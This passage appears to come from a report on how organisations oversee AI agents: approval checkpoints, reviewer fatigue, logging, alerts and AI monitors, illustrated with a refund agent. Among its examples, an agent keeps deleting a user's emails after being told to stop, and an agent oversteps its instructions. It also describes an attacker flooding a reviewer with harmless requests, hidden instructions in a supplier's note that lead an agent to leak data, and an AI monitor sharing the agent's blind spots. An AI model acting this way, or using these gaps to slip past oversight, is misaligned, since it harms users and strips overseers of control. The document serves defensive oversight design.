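The company is also a favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new code repositories. Evidence from a wider range of organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower when AI use was traceable. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", who appear to automate the most, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% before coding agents came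 into use, so agents can't fully explain why it is so low.

In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without any explicit review.

Reviewers don't seem to go easier on a change because an AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although those from all five were merged faster than human ones.

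The main problem therefore seems to be the volume of work. People can be quite critical of the agent's work they review, but they review a shrinking share of it. A deployer would miss this if it tracked how thoroughly its staff review each item but not how much goes unreviewed.

### Why people approve bad actions

People also miss errors that are directly in front of them, so workload isn't the only problem. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias: omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, where a person follows the system's wrong advice despite contradicting evidence. A refund clerk makes an omission error by not checking a refund because the agent didn't flag it, and a commission error by approving a refund that the agent describes as "within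 30 days" when the order date on the same screen is three months old.

The largest recent test of commission errors with an agent is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

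Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. If the retailer's clerks caught wrong refunds at the same rate, they would stop about 3 of the day's 20.

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated check replaces the user's approval and blocks actions it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped 6 that auto mode had let through, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

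There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so real employees may be more careful. On the other hand, people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, the kind auto mode exists to block, and Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default. An earlier version did worse, missing 17% of the 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. A clerk might also be better than an automated check at catching a mistaken refund, since the clerk can read a customer's story and notice inconsistencies.

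The same experiment suggests that vigilance declines during a session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The pattern fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

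The testers' poor performance at the start is more striking, since about 83% approved the dangerous command even then. Shorter shifts and regular breaks might make a tired overseer as reliable as a fresh one, but in this setting a fresh overseer wasn't much of a safeguard. Some of the difficulty must lie in what the request shows, what the person knows, or how much they expect it to matter.

People make similar mistakes when the stakes are real. Green cites research finding that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Studies he reviews show that automation bias can persist despite training and even explicit instructions to verify the system. Explanations don't reliably help either, and in some experiments they made people trust incorrect recommendations more.

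Mitchell and colleagues define anchoring as a greater tendency to agree with an AI system's decision when people see it before they have formed their own. Suppose the refund agent proposes paying a customer €60 for a damaged lamp. A clerk who sees that number before reading the complaint may only check that it isn't absurd, even if they might have arrived at €25 on their own. Experiments that Green cites found a related effect in simulated court decisions, where judges, law students and laypeople gave more weight to risk after seeing an algorithm's risk score. Neither source measures anchoring among people who oversee agents, so the evidence for it there comes from research with other systems.

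Overseers also take shortcuts that look sensible. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because reviewing a plan carefully helps only if the agent then follows it.

### Can required oversight make things worse?

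Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm if people are unable to provide it. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that a person be free to overrule the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. By his reading of the research, none of these approaches reliably protects people. Restricting solely automated decisions encourages people to rubber-stamp what the algorithm recommends. Freedom to overrule often makes decisions worse, as when American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and so increased the number detained.

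He then argues that an ineffective safeguard reassures the public and officials that a flawed system is safe to use, so they adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court recognised problems with COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. Oversight rules also move blame from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line staff who operate it but have little power over how it works.

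Green is also sceptical of asking overseers to disagree more often. He argues that if an algorithm is so unreliable that people must regularly overrule it, the organisation should improve it or stop using it. A target for overrides would be a poor fix. If managers told clerks to reject 5% of the refund agent's refunds when only 1% are wrong, at least four out of five rejections would deny customers money they were owed.

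He proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it planned to rely on human overseers, it could not use the algorithm without evidence that they are effective and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would then publish its justification and wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm.

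Green's evidence predates today's agents and mostly concerns algorithms that produce a score or a prediction. It also includes some success at oversight. He mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. An exception like this supports his demand for evidence in each case better than it supports a general claim that oversight fails.

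A more basic objection is that an overseer who catches a few errors is still better than none, but that depends on what the deployer would have done without one. If the retailer was going to automate refunds anyway, a clerk who stops 3 of 20 wrong refunds is a small gain. If it automated them only because a clerk would be checking, the clerk's presence led it to accept the other 17. Green is mainly worried about the second case, which is probably more common for controversial decisions, such as screening job applicants, than for routine ones.

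The public approval stage is designed for government, and it is unclear who would vote on a shop's refund agent. The requirement for evidence is easier to apply to a retailer, which could test its clerks with planted errors before counting their approval as a safeguard.

### Does watching work better than approving?

Anthropic responds to the problem of routine approval by arguing that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. They let it work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and what should matter is whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene effectively.

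The rise in interruptions gives this some support, since someone who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more often. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that fewer interventions can go together with better results, at least among people who know the product unusually well.

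But the number of interruptions doesn't show how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. A longer stretch of unapproved work also gives users more to interrupt, even if they are no more watchful. And most of the common reasons Anthropic lists have little to do with safety. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or made a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Other users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage.

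Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is evidence against routine approval, although users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. It doesn't show that watching the agent works, because auto mode has its own automated check.

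Watching an agent is also difficult for the overseer. Drawing on research that distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, Mitchell and colleagues note that people don't easily switch between the two in the middle of a task. Someone who has watched an agent do routine work for an hour has to make that switch as soon as something goes wrong. Deskilling can make this even harder over the years.

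Software is unusually well suited to this approach. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls software "somewhat the exception rather than the rule" because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the shift from approving each action to watching the agent work may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

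Refunds have neither of these advantages. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain, but one who receives €400 by mistake probably won't, so the retailer may never discover mistaken payments unless it looks for them. A developer can also undo most changes to code before anyone relies on them. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. The refund agent, by contrast, mainly sends out money that the retailer may not get back.

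So the reply is a sound argument against rules that require a person to approve everything, but Green would have no reason to defend such rules. His demand for evidence still applies, as much to a clerk who watches a screen as to one who presses a button, and interruption counts don't satisfy it.

Most deployers can't realistically have people approve every action. IMDA calls continuous oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and the refund agent is an example. Clerks who never lost concentration would still need 100 hours of work a day to check all 2,000 refunds properly, and they would find 20 errors. Deployers can instead reserve human review for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. Even Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

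## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

An approval checkpoint is worthwhile when a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to undo, and the overseer has enough time and information to catch it. When deciding which actions are risky enough to stop, a deployer therefore also has to consider how many of them its overseers can review properly in a day.

### Criteria for a checkpoint

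IMDA suggests four grounds for requiring approval:

- High stakes, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability.
- Irreversibility, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Departure from normal behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
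- Limits set by the user, such as a wish to approve any purchase above a certain amount.

These grounds work better together than alone. Every refund is a payment, so a retailer that applied the second ground literally would send all 2,000 refunds a day to a clerk, though few are large enough to justify the clerk's three minutes.

A deployer should also ask whether it can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, by its own account in IMDA's framework, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos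 counts the first group as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access within seconds, but by then someone may have read the salary list.

Limits set by users did badly in an experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

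The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that decided on each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan compared whole designs, so the cause is unclear, and some of the rule-setters joined after random assignment had ended. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. A deployer can let users tighten the limits, but it should set the firm ones itself.

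### A procedure for assigning actions

A deployer can turn these criteria into rules in five steps.

1. List every action the agent can take. The list should start from the agent's tools and permissions, because a payment tool may be able to do more than the job description mentions.
2. Remove the permissions the job doesn't need. IMDA calls for "least privilege", meaning the minimum tools and data for the task. It adds that users should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves.
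3. Block the uses of the remaining tools that must never happen. The refund agent needs the payment tool, but it never needs to pay back more than the order cost.
4. Assign what is left to approval, later review or no review, according to how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could repair it.
5. Attempt some of the forbidden actions to check that the blocks hold.

The blocks in the third step belong in the software that controls the tools, because instructions to the agent are weaker. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a stricter arrangement in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly payroll run, the company's human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer,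 and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorised limits.

The order of the rules also matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) has the software check prohibitions first, then automatic permissions, and send everything else to a person. If the automatic permissions came first, a broad rule such as "allow refunds under €200" could let through a €150 refund to a stranger's card, even if another rule prohibited it.

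For the fourth step, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three tiers of actions. Routine actions go ahead and leave a log entry, medium-risk actions go ahead and notify someone who can review them later, and high-risk actions wait for a person's approval. Its example of the middle tier is an email that the agent saves as a draft. The example is a good one because the person can still delete the draft. Reviewing an email after the agent has sent it offers much less protection.

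The same guide suggests that an agent could learn these tiers from its user and stop asking about anything the user always approves. That would be risky when people approve nearly everything, including most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, because the agent would permanently stop asking about actions they had approved carelessly.

For the retailer, the result might look like this (illustrative):

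| Action | Assignment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order, the messages and the policy | No review, but logged | It changes nothing |
| Refund up to €200 to the original card | Later review of a sample | Each loss is small, and there are 1,900 a day |
| Refund above €200 | Approval | The loss is larger and hard to recover |
| Third refund to one customer within a month | Approval | It departs from normal behaviour |
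| Refuse a refund | Later review of a sample | The retailer can still pay a customer it wrongly refused |
| Refund more than the order cost, or to a different card | Blocked | The job never requires it |
| Change a delivery address | Permission removed | The agent doesn't need it for refunds |

### Why more approvals can make an agent less safe

Even with sensible criteria, one person can receive more requests than they can handle. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with every request. Turan, an independent researcher, takes this mechanism from earlier work on fatigue and applies it to the approval of agents' actions.

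In the model, a program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C. After that, each further review costs them two percentage points of reliability, until they catch only one dangerous action in five. After ℓ reviews, their reliability is:

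r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th request, half by the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can therefore get through in two ways. The program may allow it without asking anyone if the threshold is high, or a reviewer worn out by earlier requests may approve it if the threshold is low. Lowering the threshold makes the first failure rarer and the second more common, so the safest threshold is somewhere in between.

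Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, many chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan had labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The last two groups count as dangerous.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
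|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this for a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the program sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

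These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire steadily. The data determine only where the safest setting falls, and a deployer shouldn't copy the 64% or 72% because the data are unusual. Two thirds of the actions are dangerous, whereas 1% of the retailer's refunds are wrong. The labels are also open to dispute, since three language models playing different kinds of reviewer agreed on them only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

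The model also overestimates reviewers in one way and underestimates them in another. It assumes they start out perfect, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. It also assumes they never rest or hand over to a colleague, which real reviewers can do. The model is still useful because it treats attention as limited, so sending a harmless action to a reviewer may use up attention that a later, dangerous one needs.

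### Setting a threshold for refunds

Checking all 2,000 refunds at three minutes each takes 100 hours a day, so the retailer would need 15 reviewers working seven-hour shifts with no breaks. Checking only the 100 refunds above €200 takes five hours, which one clerk can manage. Those 100 are 5% of the day's refunds but account for about 34% of the money, or €40,000 of €116,000.

The threshold makes financial sense. If errors are equally likely at every size, the day's 20 wrong refunds include one large one, worth €400, and 19 small ones, worth €760 together. A clerk who caught every error would save €80 for each hour spent checking large refunds, but only €8 for each hour spent checking small ones, which is probably less than the clerk's hourly wage.

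How the retailer divides the work may matter as much as the threshold. Suppose its clerks behaved like Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 50. One clerk who checked all 100 large refunds would catch about three quarters of the errors. Two clerks who checked 50 each would catch them all, and the work would still take five hours in total. The 15 reviewers who checked everything would catch only about 62%. Nobody has measured such a capacity for refund clerks, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

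The threshold also leaves several gaps:

- The clerk never sees 19 of the 20 wrong refunds.
- A wrongful refusal involves no payment, so it never reaches the clerk, even though the customer loses money.
- A customer who learns the limit can claim for three €150 items separately.
- If a fault raised the average small refund from €40 to €150, the agent could pay out an extra €209,000 in a day without a single request for approval.

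The retailer can close some of these gaps by capping each customer's total refunds and the daily total, and by later reviewing a sample of refusals and small payments. Automatic alerts can cover actions that need no approval. The clerk would have to approve more refunds only when a total reaches its cap.

### What a request for approval should contain

A request for approval can look harmless when the problem lies in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the overseer has no reason to refuse.

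Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The above, with exact details such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
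| The above, with the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last change rearranged the log into a statement of the consequence, and the study had too few people, only 20 per version, to establish whether this helped. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference when a violation depended on several linked steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such actions with either version. Real overseers also see far fewer unsafe requests than the participants did, which may make them less alert.

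IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and warns against long logs and raw data. This advice is consistent with the experiment if the request puts the consequence first and keeps the evidence one click away. For a large refund, the clerk might see that the agent proposes to pay €420 to the original card for a cracked screen. The request would also show that the policy requires a photograph for claims above €200, that the customer sent none, and that this would be their third refund since March. The software should take these facts from its own records, because a mistake in the agent's reasoning can reappear in a summary the agent writes. If a record is missing, the request should show that.

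Technical approval requests often don't make clear what the user would be allowing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

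Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tries to solve this in CodeBuddy, a coding assistant its own engineers use. According to Tencent's account in IMDA's framework, CodeBuddy explains complex commands and any side effects in plain language. In one example, it tells the user that a command will back up a database, compress the copy and leave the original unchanged. The explanation is in the first person, as if the agent had written it, so the user still depends on the agent to describe its own command correctly.

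CodeBuddy also limits how long some approvals last. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. This seems backwards, because a shell command can do far more damage than most edits. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user approved a similar one before. Tencent gives no figures on how often users catch a bad command.

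### Approving actions, plans or batches

An approval request can cover a single action, a plan or a batch of finished work. Reviewing each action separately lets the overseer see its exact details, which is useful for actions such as a large refund. However, it also produces the most requests and makes it hard to see how one action relates to the next.

Approving a plan lets the overseer correct the agent's approach before it does any work, with far fewer interruptions than approving each action. But even experienced developers tend to assume that the agent will do what the plan describes, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. A deployer can reduce this risk by having software compare each step with the approved plan and stop the agent if a step departs from it. Even then, the overseer can't tell from a plan to "refund customers affected by the faulty kettles" that the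 agent has misidentified some of them.

In batch review, the agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it lets people judge related actions side by side. A clerk who saw 20 proposed refunds for the same kettle might notice that five went to one address, which the clerk couldn't see from any single request. But the agent has to hold the payments until the clerk has finished, because a review can't prevent a bad refund once the money has been sent. The clerk can also miss one bad item in a large batch, so a refund above the threshold should still get its own request.

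The available options depend on the platform. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several products:

- ChatGPT Actions and the default version of Manus offer only a choice between allowing and denying an action.
- Devin, a coding agent, lets users comment on or change a plan, and Microsoft's Agent Framework does the same at checkpoints.
- Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool accept rules on which actions to allow or deny.
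- Google's Gemini command-line tool and OpenAI's Codex can ask for a specific extension when the agent needs to go beyond its current limits.

The retailer's clerks need to be able to change a proposed payment as well as approve or reject it. If a clerk thinks €25 is fair for a damaged lamp and the proposed amount is €60, a yes-or-no choice would force them to overpay the customer or refuse a valid claim.

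### When no overseer answers

If a large refund needs approval and nobody is on duty, the agent should not pay it. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, and when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. The second rule is stricter than the procedure in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, which would send an unlisted action to a person. An agent can follow both by holding the action until someone decides how to treat it.

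The retailer's system would keep the refund pending, alert a second clerk after a set time, and tell the customer that a person will decide. The approval should apply only to the refund the clerk saw. If the amount or the card changes while the request is waiting, the agent has to ask again.

Refusing by default can stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues measured this effect in a separate test without human reviewers, using software that blocked any action it judged a violation or could not assess. The software cut the number of attack runs in which an agent carried out an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. With complete records, the agents still finished at least 83% of their legitimate tasks. When parts of the record were missing, that fell to 76.7% because the software blocked more actions it couldn't assess.

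Waiting can also do harm. A customer may need the money, and an agent that stops halfway through a task may make things worse. If the refund agent cancels a replacement order and then waits overnight for permission to pay the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. Approval should therefore come before the first of the linked steps.

### Slowing the overseer down on purpose

Some researchers want to make approval harder, although most software aims to make it easy. Mitchell and colleagues describe several forms of this "strategic friction". In prior commitment, overseers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. A system can also let them choose whether to see the recommendation, or prompt them at high-stakes moments to state the assumption behind their approval.

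Prior commitment is meant to reduce anchoring. The refund clerk would read the complaint about the lamp and enter €25 before seeing that the agent had proposed €60. The difference would prompt the clerk to look again, and an auditor could compare the two recorded amounts. The clerk has to judge the case independently, but a proper check of a large refund already requires that. Prior commitment would be pointless for the 1,900 small refunds, because nobody checks them in advance.

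*To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, provides the main evidence that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. It studied people making decisions with AI advice, so it is only indirect evidence about people overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues also note initial evidence that users may dislike the systems that reduce overreliance. Users often switch off checks they find annoying, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests. A deployer can prevent that by controlling the setting centrally, but it can't stop a resentful clerk from typing any number to get to the next screen. It therefore makes sense to reserve friction for the few decisions where a mistake would be serious.

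IMDA suggests something similar for high-risk actions, where the overseer may have to write a justification before approving or rejecting. Requiring one in both cases is sensible, because a busy overseer who had to explain only refusals would have a reason to approve.

Recruitment is a good place to require a person's approval. X0PA, a company that sells recruitment software, uses agents in a process that includes ranking and interviewing candidates. According to X0PA's account in IMDA's framework, people still make the shortlisting and final selection decisions. The agents give each candidate a matching score and explain the ranking. X0PA trains users to recognise likely failures, such as an agent misreading an unusual career path, and lets them override any recommendation.

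The checkpoints are in the right places, since both decisions can keep someone from getting a job. But a recruiter who sees the score first may anchor on it, and one who reads only the top of the ranking will miss a good candidate near the bottom. Having recruiters assess a random sample of applications before seeing the scores would address both problems. X0PA doesn't report how often recruiters override its agents or whether they catch the errors they are trained to look for.

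## How is a running agent monitored and stopped?

Most of an agent's actions take effect without anyone's approval. At the retailer, 1,900 refunds a day go out this way. To catch mistakes, the deployer needs a record of the agent's actions and alarms that flag suspicious ones. The deployer also needs to be able to stop the agent even if it ignores its instructions.

### What a trace must contain

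Suppose the retailer discovers that its agent refunded an order three months after delivery, although the policy allows 30 days. The order database may have returned the wrong date, the model may have misread the right one, or someone may have edited the policy the day before. Each fault needs a different repair, and the payment record alone can't show which one occurred. A trace can, if it includes:

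- the customer's messages and every document the agent read;
- the versions of the model, instructions and policy in use at the time;
- each tool call, with its exact inputs and the result;
- the account and permissions the agent used;
- any text the model produced while planning;
- any approval, with the request as the clerk saw it;
- the time of each step, and one case number that links all the steps, including those of other agents.

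IMDA recommends monitoring an agent's exchanges with the user, its tool calls and the model's reasoning, so that deployers can locate the source of a failure. It also advises deployers to decide what a log is for before choosing what to record, and to prioritise high-risk activities such as payments and database changes. A log used to stop bad payments has to arrive within seconds, while one used to find faults afterwards can be slower but needs more detail.

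An agent's recorded reasoning sometimes explains behaviour that its actions alone do not. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and it often included personal details the application didn't need. According to IMDA, the recorded reasoning showed that the agent sometimes considered these details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything available. The testers could then write more specific instructions. But a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to the action, so tool calls and payment records are better evidence of what happened.

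### Protecting the record

IMDA wants deployers to ensure that nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures. An agent with access to the server that holds its logs might erase them while freeing disk space, and a manager might delete the record of an embarrassing failure. The simplest protection is to have the payment system and the software that relays tool calls write the log, and to store it under a separate account that the agent can't access.

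A deployer can also make tampering detectable. For each new entry, the logging software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from the entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The retailer has to keep a recent hash somewhere else, because otherwise a person with full access could recompute the whole chain.

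This doesn't help with actions that were never logged. To find them, the retailer can compare each day's logged refunds with the payments on its bank statement. Traces also contain customers' addresses and complaints, which the retailer can't keep forever. If it stores those details separately, it can erase them without breaking the chain when the retention period ends.

### Turning records into alerts

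If each refund takes ten logged steps, the refund agent produces 20,000 log entries a day, far more than anyone will read. IMDA describes three ways to pick out the entries that matter: fixed thresholds, anomaly detection and a second agent that monitors the first.

A fixed threshold raises an alert when, for example, an agent tries to open a system it has no right to use or repeats the same tool call too many times. It can also catch the fault from the previous section that raised the average small refund from €40 to €150. Suppose the software tracks the average of the last 100 small refunds and raises an alert above €60. Each faulty refund adds €1.10 to that average, so the 19th sets off the alert. At the agent's usual pace, this takes about 14 minutes. By then, the retailer has overpaid by €2,090.

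Thresholds only cover problems that somebody anticipated. Anomaly detection uses statistics or machine learning to learn what activity is normal and flag departures from it, such as a cluster of refunds to one postcode. But some departures are harmless, such as the rise in refunds after Christmas each year. Anomaly detection also misses faults that were there from the start, because they are part of the normal pattern. For example, it won't flag an agent that has always rejected complaints written in clumsy English more often than others.

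### How many alerts are real?

Suppose the retailer builds an alarm that catches 90% of wrong refunds and falsely flags 5% of correct ones. Of the day's 20 wrong refunds, it catches 18. It also flags 99 of the 1,980 correct ones, so the clerks receive about 117 alerts. The chance that any one of them is real is:

18 / (18 + 99) ≈ 15%

At three minutes each, the alerts take nearly six hours to check. The clerk who approves large refunds already spends five hours a day on them, so the retailer needs a second clerk. The time is well spent, because at an average of €58 per wrong refund, checking alerts would save about €180 an hour, compared with €80 an hour for checking large refunds. These savings depend on the software holding each flagged refund until the clerk has checked it. If the money has already gone, the retailer can only try to get it back.

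The harder problem is that clerks may stop trusting the alerts. Because 85% of them are false alarms, a clerk could learn within a few weeks to dismiss every alert without reading it. This would resemble approval fatigue, except that the clerk would be letting through cases the software had marked as suspicious.

The share of real alerts also depends on how often the agent errs, as these illustrative cases show:

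| Situation | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share real | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm as described | 117 | 18 | 15% | 5.9 |
| A stricter alarm that catches 70% and falsely flags 1% | 34 | 14 | 41% | 1.7 |
| The original alarm, after the agent improves to 2 errors a day | 102 | 2 | 2% | 5.1 |
| The original alarm, on a day when a fault causes 200 errors | 270 | 180 | 67% | 13.5 |

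When the agent improves, the clerk still gets almost as many alerts, but nearly all of them are false. A retailer should therefore reset its alarm after the agent changes. The stricter alarm misses four more errors a day but cuts the clerk's work by more than two thirds. Clerks may also check more carefully when two in five alerts are real.

The last case shows that the number of alerts is also useful information. If refunds are independent, chance will rarely move the daily count by more than about 20. A jump from 117 to 270 almost certainly means something has changed, so the retailer should look for a common cause instead of having clerks review the queued refunds one at a time.

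### Using AI to watch an agent

A second AI system can read the same conversation as the agent and judge whether the refund fits the customer's story, which a numerical threshold can't do. It can check all 2,000 refunds without getting tired, like the automated check in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. IMDA lists agents that monitor other agents in real time as one source of alerts, but also calls for some human review, partly to detect behaviour nobody accounted for.

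The main weakness of an AI monitor is that it may fail on the same cases as the agent. Both may run on the same model, or on models trained on similar data. Reid and colleagues note that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, often misstate their confidence and react to small changes in wording. A monitor built on such a model has these weaknesses too. It may also read the same material as the agent, so hidden instructions in a customer's message could mislead both.

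Suppose the policy allows returns "within 30 days" but doesn't say whether the period starts with the order or the delivery, and both the agent and the monitor use the wrong reading. If this causes 8 of the day's 20 wrong refunds, the monitor will miss all 8. If it catches 90% of the other 12, it finds about 11 errors instead of the 18 that a 90% catch rate would predict. A test with random, unrelated mistakes would still score it at 90%.

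Some indirect evidence suggests that errors coincide. Anthropic's automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. If the misses had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. These numbers are small and come from comparing a model with people, but two similar models could easily share more errors than a model and a person do.

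A deployer can reduce the overlap by choosing a monitor from a different developer and giving it the original records rather than the agent's summary. The deployer can also keep the numerical thresholds. A rule that compares the delivery date with today's date applies the reading of the policy that the retailer chose when writing the rule, however either model interprets the policy.

### What each alert should trigger

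An alert is only useful if someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. IMDA matches the response to the risk. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while more serious ones may halt the agent until a person has assessed the problem. For a catastrophic malfunction or a takeover by an attacker, IMDA suggests terminating the agent and using a fallback. Withdrawing some of the agent's permissions is a useful step between a pause and a full shutdown.

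For the retailer, this could mean (illustrative):

| Alert | Response |
|---|---|
| One small refund looks odd | Hold that refund for a clerk to review the same day |
| The average of the last 100 small refunds exceeds €60 | Pause all payments automatically and call the person on duty |
| The agent repeatedly tries to pay a different card | Withdraw the payment tool; the agent can still read orders and draft decisions for clerks |
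| An attacker seems to control the agent, or nobody can find the cause of a serious fault | Shut the agent down and switch to the fallback |

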